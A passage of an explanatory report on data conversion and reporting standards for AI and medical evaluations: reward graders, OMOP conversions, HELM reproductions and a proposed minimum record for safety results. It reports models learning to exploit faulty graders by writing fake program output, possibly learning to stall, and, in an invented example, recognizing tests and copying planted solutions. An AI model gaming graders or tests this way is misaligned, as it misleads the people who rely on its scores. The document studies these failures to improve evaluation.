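Developers have run into this problem in real training. According to a log in *iCoder-27B* (2026), a report on a coding model, "infrastructure failure was being learned as policy failure." The developers fixed this by retrying the affected attempts, marking those that still had no verdict with a value outside the normal range, and excluding them from both the group statistics and the update. *ClawGym II* (2026) similarly discards attempts in which the sandbox fails. But some software still defaults to zero. VeRL-Omni, which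 trains image and audio models, lets a designer combine several scorers. According to VeRL-Omni's *Using an External HTTP Scorer Service*, if a scorer keeps failing, the program sets its score to 0 and continues, unless the designer has marked that scorer as required. If the scorer that checks for unsafe images failed, a harmless image could get the same score as a dangerous one.

Such failures can be common. In an analysis of agent runs on Terminal-Bench, *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) excluded about 27% of trials because of infrastructure errors.

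There is still a good argument for scoring timeouts as zero. The weakest agents in that analysis ran out of time more often than they gave wrong answers, so they probably caused many of the timeouts themselves. If timeouts don't count, a stuck model gets −1.41 for a wrong answer but no penalty for stalling, so training may teach it to stall. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) compromises by ignoring temporary network and sandbox errors but giving zero for timeouts, unreadable output and running out of memory.

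This division seems reasonable, though it still gets some cases wrong. On Terminal-Bench, 11.8% of the timeouts that reached the grader passed, because the agent had already done the work when time ran out. Grading what the agent left behind is therefore fairer than an automatic zero. As in evaluations, it isn't always clear whether the agent or the server caused a failure, and *Explore More, Drift Less* offers no exact way to tell these causes apart when the agent can run any code.

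### Correct answers that graders reject

A grader can also give the wrong reward without producing an error message. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a model answer more than 250,000 mathematics problems four times each, and looked at about 226,000 answers that a widely used grading program had marked wrong. Two language models independently agreed that 38.5% of these were correct, and a manual check of 200 such cases found one mistake. The 87,000 rejected correct answers were under 9% of the roughly one million that the model produced, although the paper's abstract could be read as saying that the grader misjudged 38% of all answers.

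The most common causes were differences in language, formatting and notation. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested this more directly by rewriting correct answers without changing their meaning. Four grader configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. Two of the four were settings of the same software library, and they disagreed about half the time. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the errors under the library's default setting, so a full stop after the answer could lose the reward. Real models don't produce all these variants equally often, so the percentages are not error rates for actual training.

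Another of the four graders crashed or returned no verdict on 12.7% of equivalent answers, but it never rejected one that it could read. If the training program turns both rejections and crashes into 0, nobody can tell from the rewards which kind of repair the grader needs. The same grader also accepted some wrong answers, such as 10,001 when the answer was 10,000, because it allowed a relative error of 0.01%.

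Wrongly rejecting a correct answer does the most harm when correct answers are rare. If only one of eight attempts is correct and the grader rejects it, all eight rewards and advantages are 0, and the model learns nothing from the correct attempt. In one of Xu and colleagues' training runs, the grader found no correct attempt for 50% of prompts at an early stage, compared with 35% for the language models. The team added a small model that rechecks rejected answers. Gupta and Joshi report that this raised scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% slower.

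If a grader's errors are random, their average effect is simple. Let *a* be the share of wrong answers that it accepts and *b* the share of correct answers that it rejects. A wrong answer then earns *a* on average and a correct one earns 1 − *b*, so the gap between them is:

average advantage of a correct answer over a wrong one = 1 − *a* − *b*

If a grader accepts 10% of wrong answers (*a*) and rejects 20% of correct ones (*b*), the gap between their average rewards is 0.7 instead of 1. Subtracting the group mean removes the constant *a*, so training goes in the right direction but more slowly. If the two error rates add up to 100%, the model learns nothing, and if they exceed 100%, it learns to give wrong answers. Random errors can do little harm. In one of the 58 studies reviewed by Gupta and Joshi, a model trained with the rewards reversed for 40% of questions reached 72% on a mathematics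 benchmark, compared with 76% after clean training. But another model collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

Many grading errors follow a pattern that a model can learn. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built faulty graders for arithmetic problems. When the grader rejected correct answers in a certain format, the model stopped using that format and eventually did about as well as with a perfect grader. When the grader rejected correct answers in English, models learned to answer in Chinese. Accepting wrong answers did more damage. One grader accepted any answer that contained the word "python", and the model learned to write fake program output with made-up numbers. Its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after training without grading errors. This drop was hard to predict from the grader's error rate at the start of training.

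The evidence from the 58 studies is narrow. Of the 46 that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and some Qwen models improve even with meaningless rewards. One gained 21.4 points on a mathematics benchmark from random rewards and 29.1 from correct ones. Results on such a model may be weak evidence of how accurate a grader needs to be.

### Transformations that keep the best policy

A policy is a model's way of choosing what to do, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. Some transformations of the reward provably leave the best policy unchanged, so a converter can apply them without changing what the designer asked for.

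| Transformation | Does the best policy stay the same? |
|---|---|
| Multiply all rewards by the same positive number | Yes |
| Add a constant to every answer to one prompt, where each answer gets one reward | Yes |
| Add a constant to every step of a longer task | Only if all attempts have the same number of steps |
| Add a bonus for progress and subtract it again when progress is lost | Yes, under the conditions below |
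| Multiply each environment's rewards by its own positive number | Only if one policy is best in every environment |
| Clip the rewards | Not in general |
| Divide by the standard deviation of the group | Not in general |

Multiplying rewards by a positive number normally leaves the best policy unchanged. However, many training programs also subtract a penalty when the model drifts too far from its original behaviour. Doubling the rewards but not the penalty reduces the penalty's relative weight, so the best policy can change.

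Adding a positive constant to the reward at every step rewards an agent for taking longer. If finishing a task earns 10 and every step earns an extra 1, an agent that wastes 20 steps before finishing earns more than one that finishes immediately.

Designers often want to reward progress, because an agent may otherwise go thousands of steps without any reward. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this is safe if the bonus depends on a potential, a number that measures how far along the agent is. If Φ is the potential, the bonus for a step is:

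bonus = Φ(after the step) − Φ(before the step)

Over a whole attempt, the potentials in the middle cancel, leaving Φ(end) − Φ(start). If the potential counts as 0 once the attempt is over, the total bonus is −Φ(start), which is the same whatever the agent did. (If the program discounts later rewards, it must discount the first term in the same way.)

For a coding agent, the potential could be the number of tests that pass. The agent gains 1 when it makes a test pass and loses 1 when it breaks one. Without the loss, the reward would be very different, because the agent could break and repair the same test forever and gain 1 each time.

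Scaling each environment separately is harder to judge. A model usually has to trade off performance in one environment, such as coding, against another, such as office work, and dividing one environment's rewards by ten gives it less weight in that trade-off. The developer may want this, but it is a decision about priorities as much as a change of units. The choice of positive weights would not matter if one policy were the best in both environments.

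Dividing by the group's standard deviation can reverse which behaviour the training favours. Suppose a cautious action always earns a reward of 1, while a reckless one earns 2 in 90% of attempts and −100 in the other 10%. The reckless action earns −8.2 on average, so the best policy never takes it. But in a group with one attempt of each kind, the reckless attempt gets an advantage of +0.71 in 90% of cases and −0.71 in the other 10%, which averages +0.57. Training would therefore push the model towards the reckless action, even though every reward was recorded correctly.

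## Checking a conversion and keeping it correct

A converter can run without an error message and still assign the wrong diagnosis to thousands of patients. Its developers therefore have to test the output, ideally starting with quick checks that catch major errors.

| Check | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Count the records before and after | Lost or duplicated records | Wrong contents |
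| Check the format | Empty fields, impossible dates | Valid codes with the wrong meaning |
| Compare values with the source | Shifted averages, wrongly classified patients | Anything nobody compares |
| Re-run a known analysis | Losses that change its result | Losses that matter only for other questions |
| Convert the records back | Details that the common format dropped | Errors that the return conversion reverses |
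| Convert deliberately difficult records | Faults in unusual cases | Cases that nobody thought of |

### Counting the records

Papez and colleagues' conversion of British heart-failure records to OMOP passed this check easily. They started with 502,723 patients and ended with 502,367. The program rejected the other 356 because the start and end dates of their records were inconsistent. It also left out 88,988 consultations and 63 hospital stays that had no date, but converted about 217 million others.

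A small loss can still be uneven. *Transforming Estonian health data to the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership* (Oja, Tamm and colleagues, 2023) describes converting the records of 150,824 people, a tenth of Estonia's population. The conversion dropped 1,460 people because OMOP requires a year of birth and none of the three source databases had one for them. These people had only 2,364 entries between them, while those who remained had hundreds each on average. The loss barely affects a count of diagnoses, but it removes people who hardly ever see a doctor, which could matter in a study of access to care.

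In Every Eval Ever, the main file can store a row count and a checksum for the companion file of single tasks, so a program can detect a damaged or shortened file. But both describe the converted file, so somebody still has to compare the row count with the harness's own log to find out whether the conversion dropped any rows.

### A pass rate of 100%

Format checks are easy to automate. Every Eval Ever's validator checks for required fields, data types and permitted values. OHDSI's Data Quality Dashboard also tests whether the contents are plausible, for example whether a patient with prostate cancer is male. According to OHDSI's *Data Quality*, a check fails only if the share of rows that violate it exceeds a threshold, so a pass doesn't mean every row is right.

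Yankam, Baudoin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of OMOP-CDM on data quality insight generation*, used the dashboard on 2,154 records of respiratory patients from a hospital in Douala, Cameroon. The original records were on paper and in French. Two doctors reviewed the English translations of 90 terms and agreed on 85 of them without revision. After the first conversion to OMOP, 75 of 2,344 checks failed and the dashboard gave a "corrected" pass rate of 96%. After the team fixed some faults and converted the records again, the rate rose to 100%, although 40 checks still failed.

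The word "corrected" probably explains this. Blacketer (2022) writes that the dashboard used to count every check on an empty table as a pass, which gave users "a false sense of data quality prowess". The newer version separately labels checks that had no data and checks whose own code failed, and the corrected rate presumably leaves out both.

In Douala, most of the checks could not run, mainly because OMOP tables or columns were missing. The study's tables add up to 1,439 such checks in the first round and 1,474 in the second, leaving only about 900 that ran in each. If 40 of the failures in each round were errors in the checks themselves, the corrected pass rates would be 830 out of 865 (96%) and 860 out of 860 (100%), which match the published figures. This is a reconstruction, however, and the study's second-round counts of 2,356 passes and 40 failures add up to more than its total of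 2,374 checks.

The checks that could not run included all 287 that compare a diagnosis with the patient's sex. The hospital had recorded every patient's sex, but the converter never translated "male" and "female" into OMOP's standard codes. The database therefore scored 100% even though a standard search for female patients would presumably have found nobody. The pass rate alone does not reveal this gap, though Yankam and colleagues report it and explain its cause.

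The Estonian conversion had a lower pass rate and probably fewer serious problems. It failed 51 of 3,482 checks, and Oja and colleagues investigated each failure. In 41 cases, the measurements were reasonable and the dashboard's permitted range was too narrow. Five checks failed because more than 5% of a table's entries had no standard code. The other five involved a diagnosis that didn't fit the patient's sex, such as four records of penile cancer in women.

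A pass rate can help a team track one database through repeated corrections, as long as the same checks run each time. It is a poor way to compare databases unless the teams also publish which checks could not run. Comparing AI repositories by pass rate could easily mislead in the same way, because a collection with no recorded temperatures would pass a check that every temperature lies between 0 and 2.

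### Comparing values with the source

In the heart-failure study, the conversion left average systolic blood pressure (143.07 mmHg) and average body mass index (28.9) unchanged, but it preserved the diagnoses less well.

| Condition | Share of patients in the source | Share in OMOP | Patients missed | Patients wrongly included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) | 49.55% | 53.33% | 13 | 18,819 |
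| Cancer | 26.86% | 27.34% | 65 | 2,398 |
| Type 2 diabetes | 23.86% | 24.09% | 280 | 1,371 |
| Heart attack | 20.29% | 20.31% | 11 | 19 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 35.39% | 35.40% | 91 | 3 |

The COPD error occurred because the conversion mapped several Read codes, including some outside the original definition of COPD, to the same OMOP code. A search for that code therefore also found patients who had only the codes outside the definition. These patients made up 7% of the converted COPD group, far more than the errors of under 0.3% that Hripcsak and colleagues found with hand-built lists. A researcher comparing heart-failure patients with and without COPD would probably underestimate the difference between them.

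The automated checks missed this error because the wrongly included patients had real codes with valid dates. Papez and colleagues ran about 160 checks with Achilles, another OHDSI tool, which reported dates outside a patient's observation period, invalid patient and visit identifiers, and 33 visits that ended before they began. The team found the inclusion error by comparing the converted patient groups with the original ones.

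The share of codes that the converter mapped was no guide either. The converter found a target for 97.6% of the Read codes in use but for only 54% of laboratory entries, yet the laboratory averages that the team compared were unchanged. A mapping rate also counts codes that were given the wrong target.

Where possible, converted data should be compared with the original patient by patient or, for AI results, task by task, because errors can cancel out in the totals. The number of heart-attack patients rose by only 8, but the conversion had missed 11 and wrongly included 19. These numbers are tiny, but a conversion that missed 10,000 patients and wrongly included another 10,000 would leave the total unchanged.

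### Re-running a known analysis

Researchers can also run an entire study on both the original and the converted data. *Real‐world reproducibility study characterizing patients newly diagnosed with multiple myeloma* describes two groups of investigators who used the same extract of a British database, one working with the raw records and the other with an OMOP version. After reconciling their methods, the groups had the same number of eligible patients. The other differences were negligible and may have come from the conversion.

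This is reassuring, but the groups also used different software, so the study can't show how much of any difference came from the conversion. A cleaner test is to run the same program on both copies, as Xu, Zhou and colleagues did with one of their two methods for detecting drug side effects.

The obvious way to check a converted AI evaluation is to recompute the published score from the converted records. If a harness reports 62% and the converted instance-level records average 58%, the converter may have treated refusals, crashes or repeated attempts differently. This check takes little effort because it doesn't require running the model again. It would not detect a lost time limit or a wrong model name, since neither affects the average.

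### Converting back and testing difficult records

Ardel and colleagues suggest converting OMOP records back to FHIR to see which values the process lost, changed or preserved. In their tests, a blood pressure reading became two OMOP records and then one FHIR record again, with both numbers and their units intact. Converting back could not always recover the readable label and the name of the coding system. A list of such gaps can help people decide whether to keep the original records.

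A record that comes back unchanged may still have been converted incorrectly. The team's rules mark every returning reading as "final", so a final reading passes the test even though OMOP never stored its status. Only a preliminary reading would expose the problem. A converter that swapped the upper and lower blood pressure values in both directions would also return the record unchanged. Ardel and colleagues built most of their OMOP test records by hand, using the output of their own forward conversion as a guide, which makes shared errors like this harder to notice.

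The test records should therefore include some that may not fit the target format. *Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR) as a Meta Model* describes a patient whose race the source lists only as "multiple". FHIR has no standard way to store this, so the converted field is empty. Testing only patients with a single listed race would not reveal this problem.

Synthetic records are convenient for testing a converter because the developers know what the correct output should be. *Enhancing semantic interoperability in precision medicine* used 2,694 synthetic patients for this reason when testing a converter from OMOP to another research format, Beacon v2. A test set for a converter of AI evaluation results could include a refusal, a crash, a task with no score, a metric where lower is better, and an agent that had tools but didn't use them. If the developers wrote down the correct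 output for each case before running the converter, they would quickly notice a rule that turned missing scores into 0.

Such tests find only the faults somebody thought to look for. The COPD error depended on which British codes shared a target, and a small synthetic set would probably not have included those codes.

### What the HELM reproduction found

The best example in AI of comparison with the source is Batzner and colleagues' reproduction of old HELM results. They ran three models (Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B) on fourteen benchmarks and converted both the official records and their own to Every Eval Ever. This gave 42 model-benchmark pairs to compare.

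Tasks were matched by content, using a hash that the converter calculates for each one. The hash is a short code derived from the text of the prompt and the correct answer, and it changes if even one character differs. This matching worked for 39 of the 42 pairs. The other three were all from Entity-Matching, a benchmark built from pairs of product listings.

On Entity-Matching, the official and new records each had 1,000 examples with the same 1,000 identification numbers, but none of the examples matched. HELM numbers its examples by position, and a newer version of pandas, a popular data library, had changed the order of the rows, so the same sampling procedure with the same random seed picked different products. The team confirmed this by reproducing each selection with the pandas version from its period. Anyone who had matched the records by number would have compared answers to different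 questions and found an agreement rate that looked normal.

The empty, zero-scored outputs in the official records for Pythia came from a test of reasoning in plain language. The recipe set the software to stop at the first line break, and every answer in the official run began with one, so the software cut each answer to nothing before grading it. The zeros are therefore weak evidence of how well Pythia can reason.

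WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, showed a difference that may not be a fault. The official and new scores agreed in about 92% of cases for all three models. The recipe used a temperature of 1, so the answers could vary between runs. If a model has probability *p* of scoring 1 on a question and otherwise scores 0, the chance that two independent runs agree is:

agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

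With *p* at 4% for every question, the runs would agree 92% of the time by chance. If some questions are easier than others, the runs agree more often for the same average score, because they tend to succeed together on easy questions and fail together on hard ones. An agreement of 92% is therefore compatible with two sound runs but doesn't prove that both were sound.

The number of answers per question also differed. The recipe specified five, but the official files contained only one, and the official best-of-five score was always the same as the single-answer score. The new run kept all five, so comparing the two best-of-five scores would in effect have meant comparing one attempt with five.

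This is probably the strongest case so far for harmonizing AI results, because the converted records revealed all these problems and let the team use one method on every benchmark. The common format was not strictly necessary, since both sets of logs came from HELM and a careful analyst could have calculated the same hashes from the original files. It should help more when the logs come from different harnesses, although matching by hash would then often fail because harnesses word their prompts differently.

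However, the converted records were not always enough to identify the cause. They showed that Pythia's outputs were empty, but the team had to examine HELM's own files and code to find the line breaks and work out that the official run had probably used an outside hosting service. Some smaller differences in Pythia's answers remain unexplained. They could come from the numerical precision, the software that ran the model or several other details that nobody recorded.

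### When vocabularies, benchmarks and graders change

A correct conversion can become wrong when the target vocabulary changes. Oja and colleagues mapped Estonia's local code 9124, for vaccination against diphtheria and tetanus, to a SNOMED code for giving the vaccine. That code later lost its status as a standard concept in OMOP, so the team had to map 9124 to a code in the drug vocabulary RxNorm for the vaccine itself. A whole cancer vocabulary also lost its standard status during the project. The team recommends rechecking the mappings with every vocabulary update, before running the conversion, and uses a tool that lists targets that are no longer standard.

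*Real-World Use of Controlled Terminologies, Ontologies, and Vocabularies for Evidence Generation* (Ostropolets, Korsik and colleagues, 2026) reports other effects of such updates. When SNOMED rearranges its hierarchy, a search for a disease and everything beneath it can return different codes. When a code moves to another category, the converter may put the same record in a different table, where an old search won't find it. Until August 2024, OHDSI offered only the current version of its vocabularies for download, so a researcher who hadn't saved an old version would have struggled to repeat an old study exactly. OHDSI now publishes updates every February and August, and users can download older versions and compare them.

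OHDSI advises everyone to use the latest vocabulary version. But Roddy (2025) notes in *Managing Vocabulary in a Multi Site Data Repository* that there is no standard way to move from one version to the next, and describes a project that kept a single version until additions to the source vocabularies made an upgrade necessary. Frequent updates change the patient groups while a study is under way, but an old version leaves new codes unmapped. A sensible compromise is to fix the version for each study, name it in the results, and compare the old and new versions before upgrading.

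It can be hard to tell what caused a change when several things change at once. Hardin, Burrows and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in 13 medical data sources by comparing how often conditions and drugs appeared across vocabulary versions and data releases.

When the model, the benchmark and the grader all change, it is hard to tell which change caused a difference in AI scores. An evaluator can isolate the effect of a new grader by using it to rescore old transcripts, because the model's outputs stay the same. If a benchmark has been revised, the evaluator can compare scores on only the tasks in both versions. Neither method works if the evaluator kept only average scores.

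The mappings need a history too. OHDSI has published details for 142,113 of its mappings, including who made and reviewed each one, what tool they used, and whether the target is exact (83%), broader (17%) or narrower (under 1%). Reich, Ostropolets and Ryan (2024), in *OHDSI Standardized Vocabularies*, explain that when a source drops a code, OHDSI keeps it and adds an end date and a flag. Some coding systems also reuse an old code for something new, so OHDSI gives each meaning its own identifier and dates.

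A table that maps a public AI model name such as "gpt-4o" to a particular snapshot should also include the dates when that mapping was valid. If the dates are missing, an update to the table could assign old scores to the new snapshot without anyone noticing.

### Correcting records without erasing them

Every Eval Ever doesn't allow changes to the contents of a record once the repository has accepted it, because earlier analyses may depend on the original. Batzner and colleagues propose handling problems by adding notes and new records instead.

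| Situation | Old record | New record |
|---|---|---|
| Correction of a minor error | Stays, with a link to its replacement | Has the right value and a link back |
| Retraction | Stays, with a flag and a short reason | None |
| Dispute over a valid result | Stays, with a note that it is disputed | Optional, if someone runs the test again |
| New version of the schema | Stays valid under the old version | A migrated copy, if a tool for this exists |

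In one of their examples, an agent's developers complain that a leaderboard tested it with an outdated harness, while another contributor wants to keep the score as a record of what the leaderboard published. The maintainers would keep the score, mark it as disputed and invite the developers to submit a new result, without deciding which score is right. This is reasonable if both tests took place, since the two scores measure slightly different things.

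The policy was still a proposal when Batzner and colleagues described it, and no one had yet disputed a record. Its main weakness is that it relies on analysts to read the notes. A program that averages every score for a model will include retracted scores and count corrected results twice. The standard download would be safer if it left out retracted and replaced records unless an analyst asked for them.

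Correcting records one by one is also too slow if a converter has made the same mistake thousands of times, so it is better to fix the program and convert everything again from the source. Oja and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the whole process, including the mappings, as code with a full version history. They later reused their own process, with minor adjustments, for the prescriptions of 110,000 asthma patients and the medical records of more than 200,000 biobank donors.

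To do this for AI results, the maintainers would first have to know which records the faulty converter had produced. The main fields of an Every Eval Ever record include the schema and harness versions, but not the converter version. The maintainers would also need the original files. A harness log may still exist, but a leaderboard may have changed since somebody copied its scores, so contributors should save the page as well as the scores.

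Converting again can't repair every fault. If two source codes share a target because OMOP has no separate codes for them, a new conversion will merge them again, and the researcher will have to use the source values. A new conversion also can't repair a faulty evaluation, so Pythia's empty answers would still have scores of zero with any converter.

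## What a standard for safety evaluation results should preserve

Anyone who finds a fault in a converter can repair the results only if the information it lost still exists somewhere. Several groups have proposed what evaluators should keep or publish. The proposals that cover safety tests in the most detail are checklists for report writers, while machine-readable formats cover much less.

A checklist specifies which facts to include but not how to word them. One company may write that refusals were rare and another that the model declined 4% of prompts. Both satisfy the checklist, but anyone comparing a hundred such reports has to read them all. A machine-readable format gives each fact its own field, so a program can compare them.

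### What existing proposals ask for

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) is a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It asks developers to explain which threat a test relates to, how they graded it, which safeguards were active and how people score on the same questions. A reader gives the report 1 point, half a point or none on each criterion. The points cover only the reporting, so a badly designed test can get full marks if the developer describes it openly.

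STREAM also calls for reports to state what score would have shown that the dangerous ability was present or absent, and whether the developer set that score before running the test. A score of 58% is very weak evidence of safety if the developer decided only after seeing it that anything below 60% is safe.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the evaluators. It recommends that reports cover their expertise, who chose and paid them, what access they had and who reviewed their work. The paper examines 20 evaluation reports on leading AI systems, published between 2023 and 2025. Seven specified the evaluators' access and resources. Only three gave details of how evaluators were selected, their contracts or conflicts of interest, mostly for people hired to provide human scores for comparison. None explained what would make its results out of date.

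*Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) proposes a form with 27 questions about a benchmark, such as who made it, where its test questions came from and its known weaknesses. One completed form can serve every model tested on the benchmark. According to the form for MT-Bench, a test of conversation, the benchmark is unsuitable for assessing safety because it doesn't test for harmful outputs. A converter could usefully attach that warning to every MT-Bench score.

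Governments have mostly published guidance. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, as an initial public draft on January 30, 2026, with comments open until March 31. The document is voluntary (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that the draft suggests considering item-level results as well as averages, and treats releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers want transcripts to be a prerequisite for safety evaluations of agents. In their own tests on simulated customer service, transcripts showed that the most common violation was wrong charges and refunds, which could not be seen in the final scores.

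The AAIMES Network, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, still cited the NIST draft in its guidance in July. The AAIMES Network's *Best Practice* (2026) specifies storing full logs of the tested model and of any model that graded it, with the model version, provider, code version and settings. But it does not cover agent tests, attempts to break safeguards or tests of how a model tends to behave, which together make up much of safety testing.

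The re-run check in Evaluation Cards, which are machine-readable, doesn't cover safeguards, so a hacking score could pass it without saying whether safeguards were on. Hugging Face's Community Evals, which is also machine-readable and displays scores on a model's page, requires only a dataset, a task and a value, according to the EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*.

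| Proposal | Type | What it describes | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Checklist | A developer's report on a chemical or biological benchmark | Other dangers and kinds of test |
| Audit Cards | Checklist | The evaluators and the conditions they worked under | Detailed test methods, which it leaves to other guidance |
| Eval Factsheets | Questionnaire | A benchmark | The results of any particular run |
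| NIST AI 800-2 | Draft guidance | How to run and report automated benchmarks | Other kinds of evaluation |
| AAIMES best practice | Guidance | How to run automated tests and keep the logs | Tests of agents, safeguards and tendencies |
| Evaluation Cards | Machine-readable format and display | Published results, with details of the benchmark and model | Decisions made before or during a run, such as pilot tests |
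| Community Evals | Machine-readable format | A score on a model's page | Almost everything else, unless the contributor adds a link or notes |

### A minimum record

A shared format for safety results should combine the checklists' questions with fields that software can read. Twelve items would be enough to expose most of the conversion errors researchers have found so far.

| Item | Reason to keep it |
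|---|---|
| Risk claim tested | Without it, readers decide for themselves what the score proves. |
| Exact model and safeguards | An update or a filter can change a model's behaviour while its public name stays the same. |
| Effort and limits | A low score after one afternoon's work is weak evidence that the model lacks an ability. |
| Counts by outcome category | A refusal or a crash doesn't show inability. |
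| Original score and the conversion applied | Anyone can check the arithmetic or reverse it. |
| Grader and its measured error | A grader can be stricter with one model than with another. |
| Uncertainty | A small difference between two models may be luck. |
| Signs of test recognition or grader exploitation | The model may behave differently in real use, or may have passed without doing the task. |
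| Who ran the test | Developers and the companies they pay have an interest in the result. |
| Type of mapping and converter version | Analysts can avoid false matches and find every record that a faulty converter produced. |
| What was not run or is withheld | A partial test otherwise looks like a complete one. |
| Link to the transcripts, or a hash of them | People with access can check the other entries and see whether anyone has changed the files. |

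Some of these items need more than a single value. For effort, the record should show whether a run was a trial or the final test. Evaluators often repeat a test while they improve the prompt, and a converter that collects every log would mix the trials with the final result. AAIMES Network therefore recommends labelling each log with its purpose. It also recommends adjusting prompts on one part of the benchmark, typically 70–80% of the tasks, and reporting results only on the rest. The published score for a 200-task benchmark might then cover only 40 to 60 tasks, and the record should identify which.

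The type of mapping matters whenever an evaluator changes a benchmark but keeps its name. OpenAI, for example, made ProtocolQA's multiple-choice questions about laboratory procedures open-ended when it tested its model o3. McCaslin and colleagues accept that such changes can improve a test, but readers need to know about them. If a converter files both versions under "ProtocolQA", a model that took the harder, open-ended version will look weaker.

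Evaluators usually express uncertainty as a confidence interval. AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?* gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a second model that answers 87 correctly may be no better. If a model grades the outputs, the record needs to include a comparison of its grades with human judgements on a sample, ideally with separate error rates for harmful and harmless outputs.

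There is a good case for adding the severity of failures to the standard. The Princeton researchers point out that an ordinary accuracy score treats a wrongly formatted answer and a deleted production database as the same failure. But evaluators have no common scale for severity, so they would probably fill a compulsory field with numbers that only look comparable. Until a common scale exists, a short description of the worst failure would be more useful.

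### One result in full and in short

Suppose an outside company tests an invented model, Tern 2, on LockTest, an invented benchmark of hacking tasks. This is the full record.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk claim | Tern 2 cannot break into a small company's network without expert help. The evaluators decided before the test that a score below 20% would support this. |
| Model and safeguards | Version of October 14, 2026, through the developer's own service. Refusal training intact, input filter off. |
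| Effort and limits | Final run, after three days of work on prompts with other tasks. One attempt per task, 2 million tokens per attempt, no internet access. |
| Outcomes | 200 tasks: 30 passed, 70 failed, 60 refused, 30 stopped at the token limit, 10 crashed |
| Original score and conversion | 15.8% in the harness log (30 of 190, with crashes left out). The converter counted the crashes as failures, which gives 15.0%. |
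| Grader | A program that looks for a secret string. Reviewers read 50 of the 70 failures and found one that should have passed. |
| Uncertainty | 95% confidence interval for the 15.0%: 11% to 21% |
| Test recognition and exploitation | Tern 2 mentioned a possible test in 46 transcripts. In 4 of the 30 passes, it copied a solution left in the test environment. |
| Who ran it | An outside company that the developer chose and paid |
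| Mapping and converter | "LockTest" is a broader match, because the run used 200 of the benchmark's 260 tasks. Converter version 1.3. |
| Not run or withheld | The 60 tasks that need internet access were not run. Transcripts that contain working attacks are withheld. |
| Transcripts | Hash of the complete archive, with a copy at a government institute |

The short form is "Tern 2, LockTest, 15%". Someone who knew about the 20% threshold would conclude that Tern 2 had stayed safely below it.

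The full record doesn't support that conclusion. Half of the 200 tasks ended in a refusal, a crash or an exhausted token budget, and those results don't measure hacking ability. Neither do the four copied solutions. If the grader was right about the 70 failures, Tern 2 might have been able to solve between 26 and 130 of the tasks, or 13% to 65%. It solved 27% of the 96 tasks that it either failed or solved honestly.

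The confidence interval does not reflect this problem. It accounts for random variation in the choice of tasks and in the model's outputs, so it would be just as narrow if all 170 unsolved tasks had been genuine failures.

Someone with only the short form could not answer these questions:

- What was the test meant to show, and which score would have been worrying?
- Is the tested version the one that people use now?
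- Did safeguards hold the score down?
- Would more tokens or more attempts have raised it?
- How many of the unsolved tasks were refusals or crashes?
- Did Tern 2 do the work in the tasks it passed?
- How often did the grader make mistakes?
- Did Tern 2 suspect that it was being tested?
- Did the run cover the whole benchmark?
- Who paid for the test, and can anyone check the result?

The full record also helps the evaluators decide what to do next. They would learn far more than from repeating the same test if they gave the 30 unfinished tasks a larger token budget, repeated the 10 that crashed, and ran the 60 refused tasks on a version of the model with less refusal training.

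A complete record can still be false. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that disclosures are hard to verify, and evaluators can be wrong about their own test, as they were in the cybersecurity evaluations where Claude had internet access by mistake. The transcripts are therefore the most important of the twelve items, because they let somebody check many of the others.

### Transcripts that should not be public

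Transcripts are also the hardest item to share. Transcripts of a biology test may contain instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous, and transcripts of a safeguard test may show how to get around the safeguards. Publishing a benchmark's questions can ruin it, because developers may train later models on them. Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy, such as protecting the software around a model.

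The AAIMES Network favours openness by default, with three levels of access. The public gets enough information to understand the result. Trusted bodies, such as governments and designated evaluation networks, can see more sensitive material under controls. The model's developer may need the full details of a weakness to fix it. If evaluators can't release a dataset, they should describe how they built and checked it, and perhaps publish made-up examples.

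Under STREAM's stricter rule, developers can leave hazardous details out of a public report without losing points only if they give those details to an independent body and the body confirms this in a statement. They can also black out parts of an example. One of McCaslin and colleagues' model answers hides the pathogen and the laboratory steps but shows the structure of the question and its difficulty (54th percentile), so a reader can still learn a fair amount about the test.

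Under tiered access, outsiders have to trust a body that may have few staff and little time, and they can't look for errors that it missed. A developer could also withhold an embarrassing transcript by calling it hazardous. To make this harder, the public record should give the number of withheld transcripts and the reason for each group. Few readers would object if a developer withheld 12 of 200 transcripts for containing working attacks, but withholding 150 would need more justification.

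If the evaluators publish a hash of the transcripts when they finish the test, an institute that receives the transcripts a year later can confirm that nobody has edited them since. The hash reveals practically nothing about the contents of a long archive. But it can't restore a deleted file or show that the evaluators included every run, so somebody independent should also hold a copy of the archive.

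### Long forms and required fields

People tend not to fill in long forms. Reuel and colleagues write that earlier documentation of this kind was not widely adopted, and their own data support this. The median benchmark in Evaluation Cards has 10.7% of its 28 description fields filled in, or about three. Staufer and colleagues concede that thorough reporting takes time from evaluators who are already short of it, especially in small organizations. Longer forms would leave these evaluators less time to test models.

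McCaslin and colleagues are more optimistic. They wrote example answers for all their criteria and found that a few sentences were often enough, since a careful evaluator already knows most of the facts. That seems right for a company describing its own test, but it is less convincing for someone copying a score from another organization's paper, who can't supply facts the paper left out.

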